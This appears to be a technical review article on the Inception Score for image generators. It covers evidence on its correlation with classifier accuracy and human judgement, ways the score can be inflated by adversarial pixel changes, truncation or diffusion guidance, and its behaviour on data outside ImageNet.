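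The experiments used BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN at the time, and VQ-VAE-2, a generator that compresses images into codes and learns to produce new codes. They also varied BigGAN-deep's truncation, a setting that restricts its random inputs. Lower values give more typical images with less variety.

| Training images (256×256 pixels) | Inception Score | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 331.8 | 73.1% |
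| Photographs compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 203.9 | 69.9% |
| New images from VQ-VAE-2 | 43.4 | 54.8% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2.0 | 49.5 | 41.0% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 109.4 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 214.6 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.6 | 299.5 | 25.5% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 339.1 | 5.1% |

(The real photographs score above the ceiling of 255 for validation photographs, probably because these are training photographs, about which Inception is more certain.)

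At the lowest truncation, BigGAN-deep had a higher Inception Score than the real photographs, but a classifier trained on its images was right only 5.1% of the time. Across all eight truncation settings, the correlation between the Inception Score and the classifier's accuracy was −0.86. A researcher who chose the setting with the best Inception Score would have chosen the one with the least useful variety. These results don't show that generators with high scores are generally worse, because all the settings belong to one model and truncation deliberately gives up variety for recognisability.

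A higher Inception Score also did not mean that a model's images trained a better classifier. VQ-VAE-2 had less than half the Inception Score of BigGAN-deep at its most accurate setting, but its images trained a better classifier. At 128×128 pixels, images from another non-GAN model gave a classifier accuracy of 54.1% with a score of 17.0, while those from BigGAN-deep gave 40.6% with a score of 71.3. The mismatch was clearer still for the rebuilt photographs, which looked nearly identical to the originals and were almost as good for training, but scored 128 points lower.

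Ravuri and Vinyals conclude that the Inception Score doesn't predict this kind of accuracy. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), a survey, repeats this finding. But Ravuri and Vinyals acknowledge that the two measures improved together in an earlier comparison of smaller GANs. The score may therefore track useful variety among similar GANs but fail to when researchers compare different kinds of model or change the truncation.

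The accuracy test also shows which classes a generator reproduces poorly. Classifiers trained on BigGAN-deep's images never recognised real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. The test costs more than the Inception Score because each generator needs a newly trained classifier, which took 10 hours and about $15 of rented computing in 2019. It also can't detect memorisation, because training a classifier on exact copies of the training photographs gives the same result as training it on the originals.

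A good result on the test also doesn't guarantee that the images are useful for other purposes. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real photographs instead of replacing them, the best additions came from BigGAN-deep at low truncation, where the Inception Score was highest and variety lowest. Adding these raised the share of photographs whose right class was among the classifier's top five guesses by about 0.2%, while all the other generated images lowered it.

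## High scores from unrealistic images

A high Inception Score doesn't guarantee realistic images, because the classifier's confidence only measures how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another. Inception learned to choose among the ImageNet classes, and it has no output for "not a plausible photograph". Its probabilities add up to 1 even for unrealistic images. If stripes are enough to separate zebras from horses, a striped blob with no head or legs may get a confident zebra prediction.

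### A one-dimensional example

Barratt and Sharma illustrate the problem with single numbers instead of images. Half the data belong to class 0 and come from a normal distribution centred at −1. The other half belong to class 1 and come from a normal distribution centred at 1. Both distributions have a variance of 2, so they overlap heavily. The best possible classifier follows from Bayes' rule:

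$$p(1|x) = \frac{p(x|1)}{p(x|0) + p(x|1)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The second form comes from substituting the two normal densities, whose ratio $p(x|1)/p(x|0)$ simplifies to $e^x$. The classifier's output therefore depends only on this ratio, not on how likely $x$ is to occur. Real data would fall beyond ±10 about once in ten billion draws, but at $x = 10$ the density of class 1 is about 22,000 times that of class 0, so the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 99.995%.

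With two classes, the highest possible score is 2. Barratt and Sharma point out that a generator can reach it by outputting $-\infty$ and $+\infty$ equally often. They add that the true distribution scores lower than several poor imitations of it. The scores below are calculated from the formula.

| What the generator outputs | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| The true distribution of the data | 1.22 |
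| A normal distribution centred at 0 with variance 20 | 1.53 |
| −5 and 5, equally often | 1.92 |
| Numbers spread evenly from −100 to 100 | 1.97 |
| −10 and 10, equally often | 2.00 |

A perfect generator scores lowest here, and the gap is large because the classes overlap so much. If their centres were at −10 and 10, the true distribution would score almost 2, so exaggeration would barely raise the score.

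On ImageNet there is plenty of room for exaggeration. Yang and colleagues measured a score of 232.2 for the 50,000 validation photographs, while the limit is about 1,000. (Their result also supports the earlier inference that Barratt and Sharma's score of 63 for the validation photographs came from splitting them in class order.)

### Altering images to raise the score

Barratt and Sharma also built a generator that exploits this weakness on purpose. It works as follows:

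1. Take a starting image and choose a target class.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's probability with respect to the pixels, which shows whether making each pixel value slightly larger would raise or lower the probability.
3. Move every pixel value by 0.001 in the direction that raises the probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times, then output the image.
5. Take a new starting image and move on to the next class, returning to the first class after the thousandth.

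The pixel changes make each prediction nearly certain, and cycling through the classes spreads the predictions evenly across them, so the score comes close to its maximum. Steps 2 and 3 are a standard method for making adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network give a wrong answer. After a hundred steps, each pixel value has changed by at most 0.1, which is a tenth of the range if the values run from 0 to 1.

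The generator scored 986 when it started from random pixels. Barratt and Sharma then started from the outputs of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and got a score of about 900. They reported that the altered images looked no more like natural images than the GAN's original outputs.

An ordinary GAN is unlikely to produce such images by accident, because its training doesn't use the gradients of the scoring network. The altered images may also score highly only on the network that Barratt and Sharma used to make them. They don't report scoring the images with a second classifier, which would be an easy way to detect this kind of manipulation.

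### Training a generator on the score

Salimans and colleagues warned in 2016 that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples. The score is closely related to the training objective of CatGAN, an earlier model, and they reported less success when training with such an objective.

Ten years later, Yang and colleagues further trained pMF-B, a strong ImageNet generator that produces an image in a single pass through the network, on Inception-based measures. These measures need tens of thousands of images, far too many to process at every training step. The researchers therefore computed each measure over a large pool of recent images, but adjusted the generator using only the latest 1,024.

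Their main experiments optimised FID, but they found the same approach could also optimise the Inception Score. In a stress test, they optimised Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660, nearly three times that of real photographs, and its FID was better than before the extra training. But the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours.

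To check results like this, the researchers used a distance ratio averaged over six networks, including Inception. For each network, they measured how far the generated images were from the training photographs, then divided by the same distance for real validation photographs. A ratio of 1 means the generated images did as well as real photographs, and a higher ratio is worse.

| Images | Inception Score | FID | Six-network ratio |
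|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 232.2 | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| pMF-B before extra training | 254.6 | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Trained on FID at the usual learning rate | 294.5 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| Trained on the same distance in SigLIP 2's features | 399.4 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Stress test | 660 | 2.09 | 50.66 |

Beyond the stress test, Yang and colleagues repeatedly saw similar versions get Inception Scores of 500 to 900 and FIDs of 0.9 to 2.1 despite producing poor images.

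Gentler training on FID produced a version with an FID of 0.81. Its images looked better than the original's, but not as good as those from versions trained with newer networks such as SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text. The SigLIP 2 version produced objects with better structure and had an Inception Score of 399.4. A large rise in the score can therefore accompany either better images or ruined ones.

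FID can also improve when images get visibly worse, although it should be harder to exploit because it compares generated images with real ones. In *AdvFD* (2026), researchers left the same pMF-B generator unchanged and learned a single pattern to add to all its images, with lower FID as the only objective. The pattern reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but added visible high-frequency artifacts.

Training on FID doesn't always end this way. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) used it as a reward for a diffusion model, and FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77, with a modest drop in recall, a measure of variety. The equivalent distance computed with DINOv2, a newer network not used in the reward, also improved. This is good evidence that the gains weren't specific to Inception, though it comes from automatic measures rather than human judges.

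Researchers are still experimenting with such rewards. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (October 2026) rewards each image by how much adding more images like it would lower FID, but keeps the generator itself frozen.

### Choosing models by the score

Most researchers who use the Inception Score train their generators on another objective, and may use the score to choose between generators or to decide when to stop training. This optimizes the score much less than training on it would, because the researchers can pick only from generators that the other objective produced.

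Barratt and Sharma argue that selecting models by their score also favours adversarial examples. They note that papers commonly use the score to choose stopping points, training settings and even network designs. They suggest that a whole field could drift towards adversarial examples by rewarding high scores, though they expect a significant effect only over a long period. They give no experimental evidence for either claim.

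The best evidence of harm from selection comes from a comparison that Yang and colleagues ran to find the best pool size for training pMF-B on FID.

| Images in the pool | Inception Score | FID | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 280.0 | 1.05 | 11.89 |
| 10,000 | 283.9 | 0.93 | 11.71 |
| 50,000 | 288.3 | 0.89 | 10.91 |
| 100,000 | 288.8 | 0.93 | 11.15 |
| 500,000 | 294.4 | 1.22 | 17.67 |

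The Inception Score rises with every increase in pool size, so someone choosing by this score would pick the pool of 500,000. That pool gives the worst six-network ratio, worse even than the generator's before extra training. FID would have led to the right choice. This is only one comparison, and the researchers don't report human ratings for these versions.

*AdaGen* (2026) gives a related example with FID. The researchers kept an image generator fixed and trained a small network to choose the generator's sampling settings, with FID as the reward. When all images shared the same settings, the generator reached a good FID of 2.56 in eight sampling steps, but the researchers found the image quality unsatisfactory.

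Selecting for a high Inception Score can also favour recognisable images at the expense of variety. BigGAN-deep got its highest score at the truncation setting that produced the least useful images for training a classifier.

Selecting images by score can also help. In the 2016 rater experiment, workers found it harder to tell generated images from real ones when the researchers kept only the top-scoring 1%. The generator was much weaker, and its samples probably included many unrecognisable images that this selection removed. None of these experiments used the Inception Score to choose when to stop training and then had people judge the result, so the harm from that common practice is unknown.

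### Noise, blur and other damage

A useful score should get worse when images are visibly damaged. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) tested this in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, the paper that introduced FID. They applied six kinds of damage at increasing strengths to images from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

| Damage | Strongest version |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | a mixture of 75% noise and 25% original image |
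| Gaussian blur | smoothing with a standard deviation of 4 |
| Black rectangles | five at random positions, scaled to 75% of the image size |
| Swirl | a whirlpool-like twist around the centre |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 30% of pixels changed to black or white |
| Contamination | 75% of the faces replaced with ImageNet photographs |

To compare the two measures, the researchers turned the Inception Score into a distance by subtracting it from one of its upper limits, the number of images. Both measures should then increase with the damage. FID rose steadily in all six tests. The distance based on the Inception Score fluctuated or stayed flat, and in the worst case it fell, meaning that the score improved as the damage increased.

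The contamination test is an unfair test of the Inception Score, because adding photographs of a thousand kinds of object should raise a score that increases with variety across those classes.

The other five tests are fairer, but faces are a hard case because ImageNet has no class for them. The classifier's predictions are probably vague even for undamaged faces, so damage can't lower its confidence much. When Benny and colleagues damaged images of handwritten digits and used a classifier trained on digits, the Inception Score did fall. Heusel and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against using the score to detect damage in faces, but weaker evidence against using it for objects the classifier was trained to recognize.

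### Comparisons with human judgement since 2016

Large studies of human judgement have mostly tested FID, so they provide only indirect evidence about the Inception Score. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) describes a more careful version of the 2016 rater experiment. For each generator, 30 people looked at 50 real and 50 generated images each, with no time limit. They first had to pass a separate test by correctly identifying at least 65% of the real images and at least 65% of the generated ones. The result is the percentage of mistakes, so 50% means that people can't tell the images apart.

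On small images of faces, people made mistakes 50.7% of the time with StyleGAN and 40.3% with ProGAN, another GAN. FID ranked them in the opposite order, with 131.7 for StyleGAN and 2.5 for ProGAN. Better images should have more human errors and a lower FID, so a perfect rank correlation between the two would be −1. Across six sets of generated faces, it was −0.03.

The correlation was −0.28 for images from five ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.60, the wrong direction, but with only four generators this could easily be chance. Zhou, Gordon and colleagues did not compare the Inception Score with their human results, so *HYPE* can't show how well the score agrees with people.

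*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) included the Inception Score among its 17 measures and covered 41 generators trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. At least 25 people judged each generator, and the 1,036 participants gave about 207,000 responses. Each person practised on 40 images, then judged 200 more, half of them real, and learned the right answer after every response.

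Outside CIFAR-10, the researchers found no strong correlation between human judgement and any common Inception-based measure. This finding is about the measures as a group. The researchers may also have calculated the Inception Score unusually, because their appendix defines $p(y)$ as the frequency of labels in the training data instead of the average prediction for the generated images.

Much of the disagreement came from diffusion models, which people found more realistic than their FID scores indicated. On ImageNet, people mistook real and generated images for each other 30.9% of the time with the diffusion model LDM and 15.3% of the time with StyleGAN-XL. Yet StyleGAN-XL had the better (lower) FID, at 2.91 to LDM's 4.29.

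Stein and colleagues tested whether FID ranked the diffusion models poorly because their images lacked variety, which FID measures but people judging one image at a time can't see. They measured variety within each ImageNet class and found that GigaGAN was further from the variety of real photographs than most of the diffusion models, yet had a better FID than most of them. Lack of variety therefore doesn't explain the diffusion models' poor FID rankings. This explanation would be even weaker for the Inception Score, which barely measures variety within a class.

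CIFAR-10 may be easier for Inception-based measures because its generators differ so much in quality. Human error on CIFAR-10 ranged from 8.8% for the weakest generator to 43.7% for the best. The 2016 evidence fits this explanation, since it also came from CIFAR-10 and included generators that had partly collapsed. The score also detects complete failure on ImageNet. When Yang and colleagues made JiT-L generate images in one step instead of the 50 it was designed for, its score fell from 288.5 to 2.0.

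The same researchers ran a human study in 2026 that collected 2,929 votes from 17 people. Voters saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or called a tie. In all three families of generator tested, voters preferred the version trained on distances from SigLIP 2, Inception and a third network over the version before that training.

The improvement that voters saw also appeared in the Inception Score, which rose from 267.2 to 310.1 for pMF-H, a larger relative of pMF-B. This isn't a fully independent test, because the training included an Inception-based distance. In comparisons with real photographs, the trained pMF-H did better than any other generator in the study, but voters still preferred the photographs, whose Inception Score was only 232.2.

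## Why generated images can outscore real ones

On ImageNet, recent generators usually get a higher Inception Score than real photographs. Yang and colleagues used one program to score 27 generators at 256×256 pixels, counting different versions of a model separately. All 27 scored higher than the 50,000 validation photographs, ranging from 256.7 to 318.8 compared with 232.2 for the photographs. The small-sample bias that Chong and Forsyth describe can't explain this, because it lowers scores, generally by more when the classifier is more certain. If anything, it makes the generators' lead look smaller than it is.

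### What real photographs score

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) measured the Inception Score of real ImageNet photographs at three sizes in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, the paper that introduced BigGAN.

| Image size (pixels) | Validation photographs | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | 166 | 233 |
| 256×256 | 234 | 377 |
| 512×512 | 241 | 348 |

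Later measurements for unseen validation photographs at 256 pixels agree closely. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), which introduced the VAR generator, gives 236.9, and Yang and colleagues report 232.2. Both values are a little below the ceiling of 255 that follows from the classifier's average uncertainty about these photographs.

The figure of 233 for real images is easy to misuse. The BigGAN paper's introduction compares the previous best GAN's score of 52.5 with "233 for real data", but 233 is the score of the training photographs at 128 pixels. The validation score at 256 pixels is almost the same by coincidence. Unseen photographs at 128 pixels score only 166, probably because enlarging such small images to 299 pixels leaves them blurry. A 128-pixel generator that scores 200 is therefore well above unseen photographs, but someone comparing it with 233 would think it falls short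 of real images.

Training photographs score higher because Inception learned from those same images. At 256 pixels the difference is 61%, and nobody looking at the two sets would find one of them 61% clearer. (The training value is also less settled. Ravuri and Vinyals got 331.8 for real photographs at the same size, compared with 377 here.)

### Truncation in BigGAN

During training, BigGAN generates images from random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To truncate this distribution, the researcher picks a threshold and redraws every number further from zero than the threshold, without changing the network. As the threshold shrinks, the images for each class move towards the generator's most typical image of that class.

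Truncation gives the generator inputs that are far from those it was trained on. BigGAN-deep takes a vector of 128 random numbers, which typically has a length of about 11.3. A threshold of 0.5 reduces the typical length to about 3.2, and such a short vector would practically never occur in training. Some generators then produce images with saturated colours. Only 16% of Brock and colleagues' models tolerated truncation at first. Adding a penalty that makes the generator respond more smoothly to its inputs raised the share to 60%.

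They reported the original BigGAN at four settings. The table gives its results at 256 pixels.

| Truncation setting | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 142.3 | 8.7 |
| Best FID | 178.0 | 7.7 |
| Score matched to validation photographs | 233.1 | 9.3 |
| Highest score | 291 | 25 |

A little truncation improves both the Inception Score and FID because it removes poor images. Further truncation keeps raising the Inception Score but makes FID much worse. Brock and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of variety within classes, which FID penalises.

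The paper's abstract reports a score of 166.5 at 128 pixels, more than three times the previous record. The researchers got this score by choosing the truncation setting that matched the score of the validation photographs. With stronger truncation, BigGAN-deep could score 253 at the same size.

Stronger truncation doesn't raise the score on every dataset. On JFT-300M, a much larger photo collection, Brock and colleagues usually got the highest score at moderate truncation, using a classifier trained on that collection. They suspect this is because JFT's classes are more varied and its photographs often contain several objects at different scales.

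### How guidance works

Truncation doesn't carry over to diffusion models. These start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time, and Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, found that simply reducing the randomness gave blurry images. They introduced classifier guidance instead. To generate an image of class $c$, their program does the following:

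1. Start with an image of pure noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to predict the mean and variance of a slightly cleaner image.
3. Run the current noisy image through a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, and compute how changing each pixel would change $\log p(c|x)$.
4. Shift the predicted mean in the direction that raises $\log p(c|x)$, by an amount that depends on the guidance scale.
5. Draw the next image around the shifted mean, and repeat from step 2, usually 250 times in all.

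If $p(x|c)$ is the model's distribution of images for class $c$ and $w$ is the strength of guidance, the result is approximately a sample from a new distribution:

$$\tilde p(x|c) \;\propto\; p(x|c)\; p(c|x)^w$$

With $w = 0$ this is the original model. As $w$ grows, images that the classifier assigns confidently to class $c$ become more common.

The method resembles an adversarial attack, since it follows a classifier's gradient to make the classifier more certain. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, asked whether it raised classifier-based scores only for that reason. (Tim Salimans was also the lead author of the 2016 paper that introduced the Inception Score.) They removed the classifier by using Bayes' rule, which says that $p(c|x)$ is proportional to $p(x|c)/p(x)$ for a fixed class. The gradient of its logarithm is therefore

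$$\nabla_x \log p(c|x) = \nabla_x \log p(x|c) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

and substituting this into the guided distribution gives

$$\nabla_x \log \tilde p(x|c) = (1+w)\,\nabla_x \log p(x|c) - w\,\nabla_x \log p(x)$$

A diffusion model learns these gradients in the form of noise predictions, written $\epsilon$. At each step the program makes one prediction with the label and one without, then combines them:

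$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x, c) - w\,\epsilon(x)$$

One network can make both predictions if the researchers hide the label from it for a fraction of the training images. Ho and Salimans found that 10% and 20% worked about equally well and 50% worked worse. However, the network has to run twice per step.

Classifier-free guidance raised the Inception Score about as effectively as classifier guidance, even though no classifier was used in sampling. Its derivation from an implicit classifier is exact only if the conditional and unconditional predictions are both exact. With real networks, the combined prediction generally doesn't correspond to the gradient of any classifier, so Ho and Salimans conclude that guidance doesn't work merely by adversarially attacking a classifier.

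(Papers number the strength differently. Many use $1+w$ as the scale, so a "guidance scale of 1" can mean no guidance at all.)

### Why guidance raises the score

The score is $e^{H(y)}/e^{H(y|x)}$. In an ImageNet evaluation, the researcher requests all 1,000 classes equally often, and guidance makes each image more typical of its requested class. The average prediction stays spread over all the classes, which keeps $H(y)$ high. Individual predictions become more certain, which lowers $H(y|x)$ and raises the score. The guiding classifier and Inception are different models, but they were trained on the same classes and usually give an image the same label.

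Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional example shows this exactly. It has two overlapping classes centred at −1 and 1, and applying the guidance formula to both gives these results.

| Guidance strength $w$ | Centre of class 1 | Standard deviation within the class | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true data) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 0.93 | 1.54 |

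The two classes are mirror images, so $H(y)$ is $\ln 2$ in every row and the score rises only because $H(y|x)$ falls. The classes move apart and each becomes narrower. Ho and Salimans show the same behaviour for three classes in two dimensions. On ImageNet, *What does guidance do?* (2024) found that stronger classifier guidance kept moving samples further along the direction that separates the average images of the groups being compared.

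Guidance can also lower the score. When Dhariwal and Nichol guided a model trained without labels at a scale of 1, its Inception Score fell from 39.7 to 32.9. The guiding classifier gave the requested classes a probability of around 50%, but the images didn't look like those classes. Raising the scale to 10 fixed this and brought the score to 95.4.

### What stronger guidance costs

Dhariwal and Nichol also guided a model that already used labels, at 256 pixels, and reported precision and recall. Both metrics treat an image as a point in a network's feature space. Each generated image gets a ball that reaches to one of its nearest generated neighbours, and recall is the share of real photographs that fall inside at least one ball. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around a real photograph. High recall should mean variety, and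 high precision should mean realism.

| Guidance scale | Inception Score | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101.0 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 186.7 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 283.9 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

As the guidance scale increases from 1 to 10, the Inception Score rises by half, while FID doubles and recall falls by more than a third. Ho and Salimans tested classifier-free guidance at more closely spaced scales, using 128×128 images. At that resolution, real photographs held out from training have an Inception Score of 166.

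| Guidance strength $w$ | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 7.27 |
| 0.1 | 106.1 | 4.53 |
| 0.3 | 158.5 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 208.0 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 298.0 | 7.86 |
| 4 | 421.0 | 21.53 |

If the classifier's average prediction were spread evenly across all classes, a score of 82.5 would mean that it spreads its probability over effectively 12 classes per image, and a score of 421 would mean 2.4. The figure for real photographs at that size would be about 6. Ho and Salimans report that their strongly guided images had saturated colours and less variety.

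The best FID here comes at an Inception Score of 158.5, close to the real photographs' 166. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found something similar at 256 pixels, where the best FID in its guidance sweep, 3.21, came with an Inception Score of 220.6. BigGAN's best FID came at an Inception Score of 178, much further below the score of real images at that size.

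Newer work shows the same trade-off with variety. *Acceleration of Diffusion Language Model through Discrete Average Generator* (2026) tested five guidance scales on ImageNet, and each increase raised precision and lowered recall. The best FID came at a scale of 3 when the generator took four steps and at 1.5 when it took eight, because the extra steps had already made the images clearer.

### Current results on ImageNet

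By 2025, some diffusion models matched the real photographs' score without guidance. One was RAE, from *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), which generates the features of a pretrained vision network and decodes them into an image. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) lists RAE's scores with and without guidance. PixSGR, from *Advanced Pixel Diffusion Model with Guided Sparse Global Refinement* (2026), generates pixels directly. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) compresses the features further to reduce computation. The table adds two guided models, JiT-H and DDT-XL, as measured by Yang and colleagues.

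| Images (256×256 pixels) | Guidance | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | – | 232.2 | 1.68 |
| Pooled autoencoder, 4×4 version | no | 146.1 | 7.19 |
| Pooled autoencoder, 4×4 version | yes | 258.0 | 1.29 |
| PixSGR-H/16 | no | 237.4 | 2.22 |
| RAE | no | 242.9 | 1.51 |
| RAE | yes | 262.6 | 1.13 |
| JiT-H | yes | 296.0 | 1.97 |
| DDT-XL | yes | 309.3 | 1.26 |

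Dhariwal and Nichol's unguided model scored 101 in 2021, so PixSGR and RAE are a large advance in what the models learn, rather than in how researchers sample from them. The pooled autoencoder still depends heavily on internal guidance, which steers sampling away from a rougher prediction made partway through the same network.

Few-step generators also score above real photographs. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports an Inception Score of 282.0 and an FID of 1.11.

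The best FID now occurs at an Inception Score above that of real photographs. RAE's FID improves from 1.51 to 1.13 as its Inception Score rises further above the real photographs' 232. This may be because these papers compute FID against the training photographs, which have far higher Inception Scores than unseen ones. The generators were trained on the same photographs as Inception, so their images may share some of the details that lead to confident predictions on the training set. That would raise the score without making the images any clearer. A researcher could test this by training the generator and the classifier on separate halves of ImageNet and measuring how much of the generated images' lead over real ones remained.

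### Clearer images or more typical ones

Researchers interpret high scores in two ways. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) treats a higher score as a sign of fewer malformed images, reasoning that such images make the classifier less certain. Its guidance method gained 5 points of Inception Score and 8 points of precision at the best setting, without a significant loss of recall. *IDEAL* (2026) discounts a rival model's higher score, arguing that confident classification doesn't necessarily reflect realism. That is true, but the argument also favors the paper's own lower-scoring model.

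The first interpretation fits weak generators. Dhariwal and Nichol's unguided model scored far below real photographs, and moderate guidance more than halved its FID. The interpretation is hard to extend to scores above 232. If the score measured only clarity at this level, voters in Yang and colleagues' study should have preferred images from the generator that scored 310.1 over real photographs, but they did not.

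Precision measurements support the view that generated images are more typical than real ones. About a quarter of the validation photographs fall outside the region that the program draws around the reference photographs, which gives them a precision of 0.75. All 27 generators in Yang and colleagues' comparison have a higher precision, from 0.76 to 0.82, so a smaller share of their images falls outside the region.

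In Dhariwal and Nichol's examples, BigGAN-deep left out kinds of images that their guided diffusion model produced: close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, cheeseburgers from different angles, and a tench (a fish that anglers like to be photographed with) with no one holding it.

Recall is 0.66 for the real photographs. Of the 27 generators, 18 are below that, four equal it and five exceed it. But generators with higher Inception Scores don't tend to have lower recall. The correlation between score and recall is about 0.3 across all 27, and close to zero without the five versions that Yang and colleagues trained on feature distances. DDT-XL scores 309.3 and matches the real photographs' recall. RAE's recall rises with guidance, from 0.63 to 0.67. So stronger guidance of the usual kind reduces a given model's variety, but a high score alone doesn't show that one model is less varied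 than another.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) point out in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* that outliers distort recall. A malformed image lies far from its neighbours, so its ball is huge and may cover many real photographs it doesn't resemble. Some of the fall in recall under guidance may therefore come from removing bad images. A model can also have high recall and still produce repetitive images. *The Vendi Score* (2022), which measures how much generated images differ from one another, found that Dhariwal and Nichol's model had a recall of 0.52 on pictures of cats but low internal variety.

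The evidence fits a combination of the two interpretations. A rising score usually means clearer images until it reaches roughly the score of real photographs. Above that score, the generated images are easier for the classifier to label than real ones, which can happen because they are too typical, resemble Inception's training photographs, or both.

### Aiming for the real photographs' score

A perfect imitation of unseen photographs would score about 234 at 256 pixels, so matching the real photographs' score is a better target than getting the highest possible score. But this target is easy to hit, because truncation or guidance can set many generators to almost any score in a wide range. Very different generators can therefore end up with the same score. For example, BigGAN with truncation scores 233.1 and has an FID of 9.3, while PixSGR without guidance scores 237.4 and has an FID of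 2.22.

A generator that never drew 250 of the 1,000 classes could also score 234, if its images were less ambiguous than real photographs.

The real photographs' score is more useful as a common setting for comparing generators. In 2018, Brock and colleagues adjusted truncation until each model's score matched that of the validation photographs, then compared the models' FID. Guidance could be adjusted in the same way and the models compared on recall or human judgments as well as FID, provided the same program scores the real and generated images at the same size. The unguided score is also worth publishing because it shows how closely the model learned the photographs before anyone adjusted the sampling.

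## Using the score on images outside ImageNet

Researchers also compute the Inception Score for generators of faces, bedrooms, surgical scenes and other subjects outside ImageNet's classes. The classifier has no output for "none of these classes", so it spreads its probability over classes that share a shape, colour or texture with the image.

Neither entropy keeps its intended meaning on images outside ImageNet. $H(y|x)$ can be high for a sharp photograph of something outside the classifier's training classes, so it no longer separates clear images from unclear ones. $H(y)$ measures how many ImageNet classes the images resemble, which may have little to do with how many kinds of thing they show. The ideal value of $H(y)$ also changes. Real CIFAR-10 photographs cover an effective 285 or so ImageNet classes, so a perfect generator would also cover about 285. A generator that covered 400 would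 be further from the data, but its higher $H(y)$ would raise its score.

### CIFAR-10 under ImageNet labels

Barratt and Sharma list the ten classes that Inception predicts most for CIFAR-10: moving van, sorrel, container ship, airliner, threshing machine, hartebeest, amphibian, Japanese spaniel, fox squirrel and milk can. They find several of these bizarre and conclude that the average prediction is far from correct.

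Most of the top ten classes that Inception predicts for CIFAR-10 are closely related to a CIFAR-10 category, so the list makes more sense than Barratt and Sharma suggest. ImageNet's sorrel is a reddish-brown horse, not the garden herb they describe, and its amphibian is a vehicle that drives on land and water. ImageNet has no deer class, so the hartebeest, an antelope, is a reasonable substitute. Milk can and fox squirrel are harder to explain. Barratt and Sharma suggest that odd classes reach the top ten partly because Inception divides the probability for common animals among many breeds.

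The predictions are also uncertain. Their average entropy is 4.66 bits, which is closer to the 6.51 for random pixels than to the 1.97 for ImageNet photographs. Mismatched classes may not be the only cause, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and blur when enlarged. Measuring the entropy of predictions for ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels would show how much of the uncertainty comes from blur.

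Inception is much less certain about some categories than others. Zhou and colleagues found an average entropy of 2.14 for real images of trucks and 3.80 for real images of birds. They don't state the unit, but nats would fit Barratt and Sharma's overall average of 3.23 nats. If the unit is nats, Inception spreads its probability over an effective 8 or 9 classes for a truck and 45 for a bird. A generator that replaced all its birds with trucks would lower $H(y|x)$ by about 0.17 nats, which alone would raise the score by 18%. Losing the bird-like labels would also lower $H(y)$, which would offset some or all of this gain.

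### Whether the score still measures diversity

Zhou and colleagues argue that the score can measure diversity on CIFAR-10 even though neither of its two entropy terms works on its own. $H(y)$ usually fell as their GANs trained, although they expected it to rise, and $H(y|x)$ depends heavily on the image's category. But the two terms are strongly correlated, so they return to the original formula, which gives a higher score when the predictions for individual images differ more from the average prediction.

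On this view, the labels don't have to be right. If Inception labelled every frog a milk can, frogs would still add to the score as long as other categories got other labels. But the simulation behind this argument used completely certain predictions, and real CIFAR-10 predictions are spread over about 25 classes.

The researchers found no evidence that the score measures the quality of individual images. They suggest that it may appear to do so because quality and diversity usually improve together.

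The 2016 ablations fit this argument, because the GAN without the features meant to prevent collapse scored lowest. The experiment with human raters fits it less well, because people found it harder to identify individual images as generated when only the top-scoring ones were selected. This suggests that the score carries some information about quality.

Another possible explanation is that selecting images by score favoured trucks over birds. If the GAN also generated more convincing trucks than birds, accuracy would have fallen even if the score were unrelated to quality within a category. Selecting the top 1% separately within each category would have tested this.

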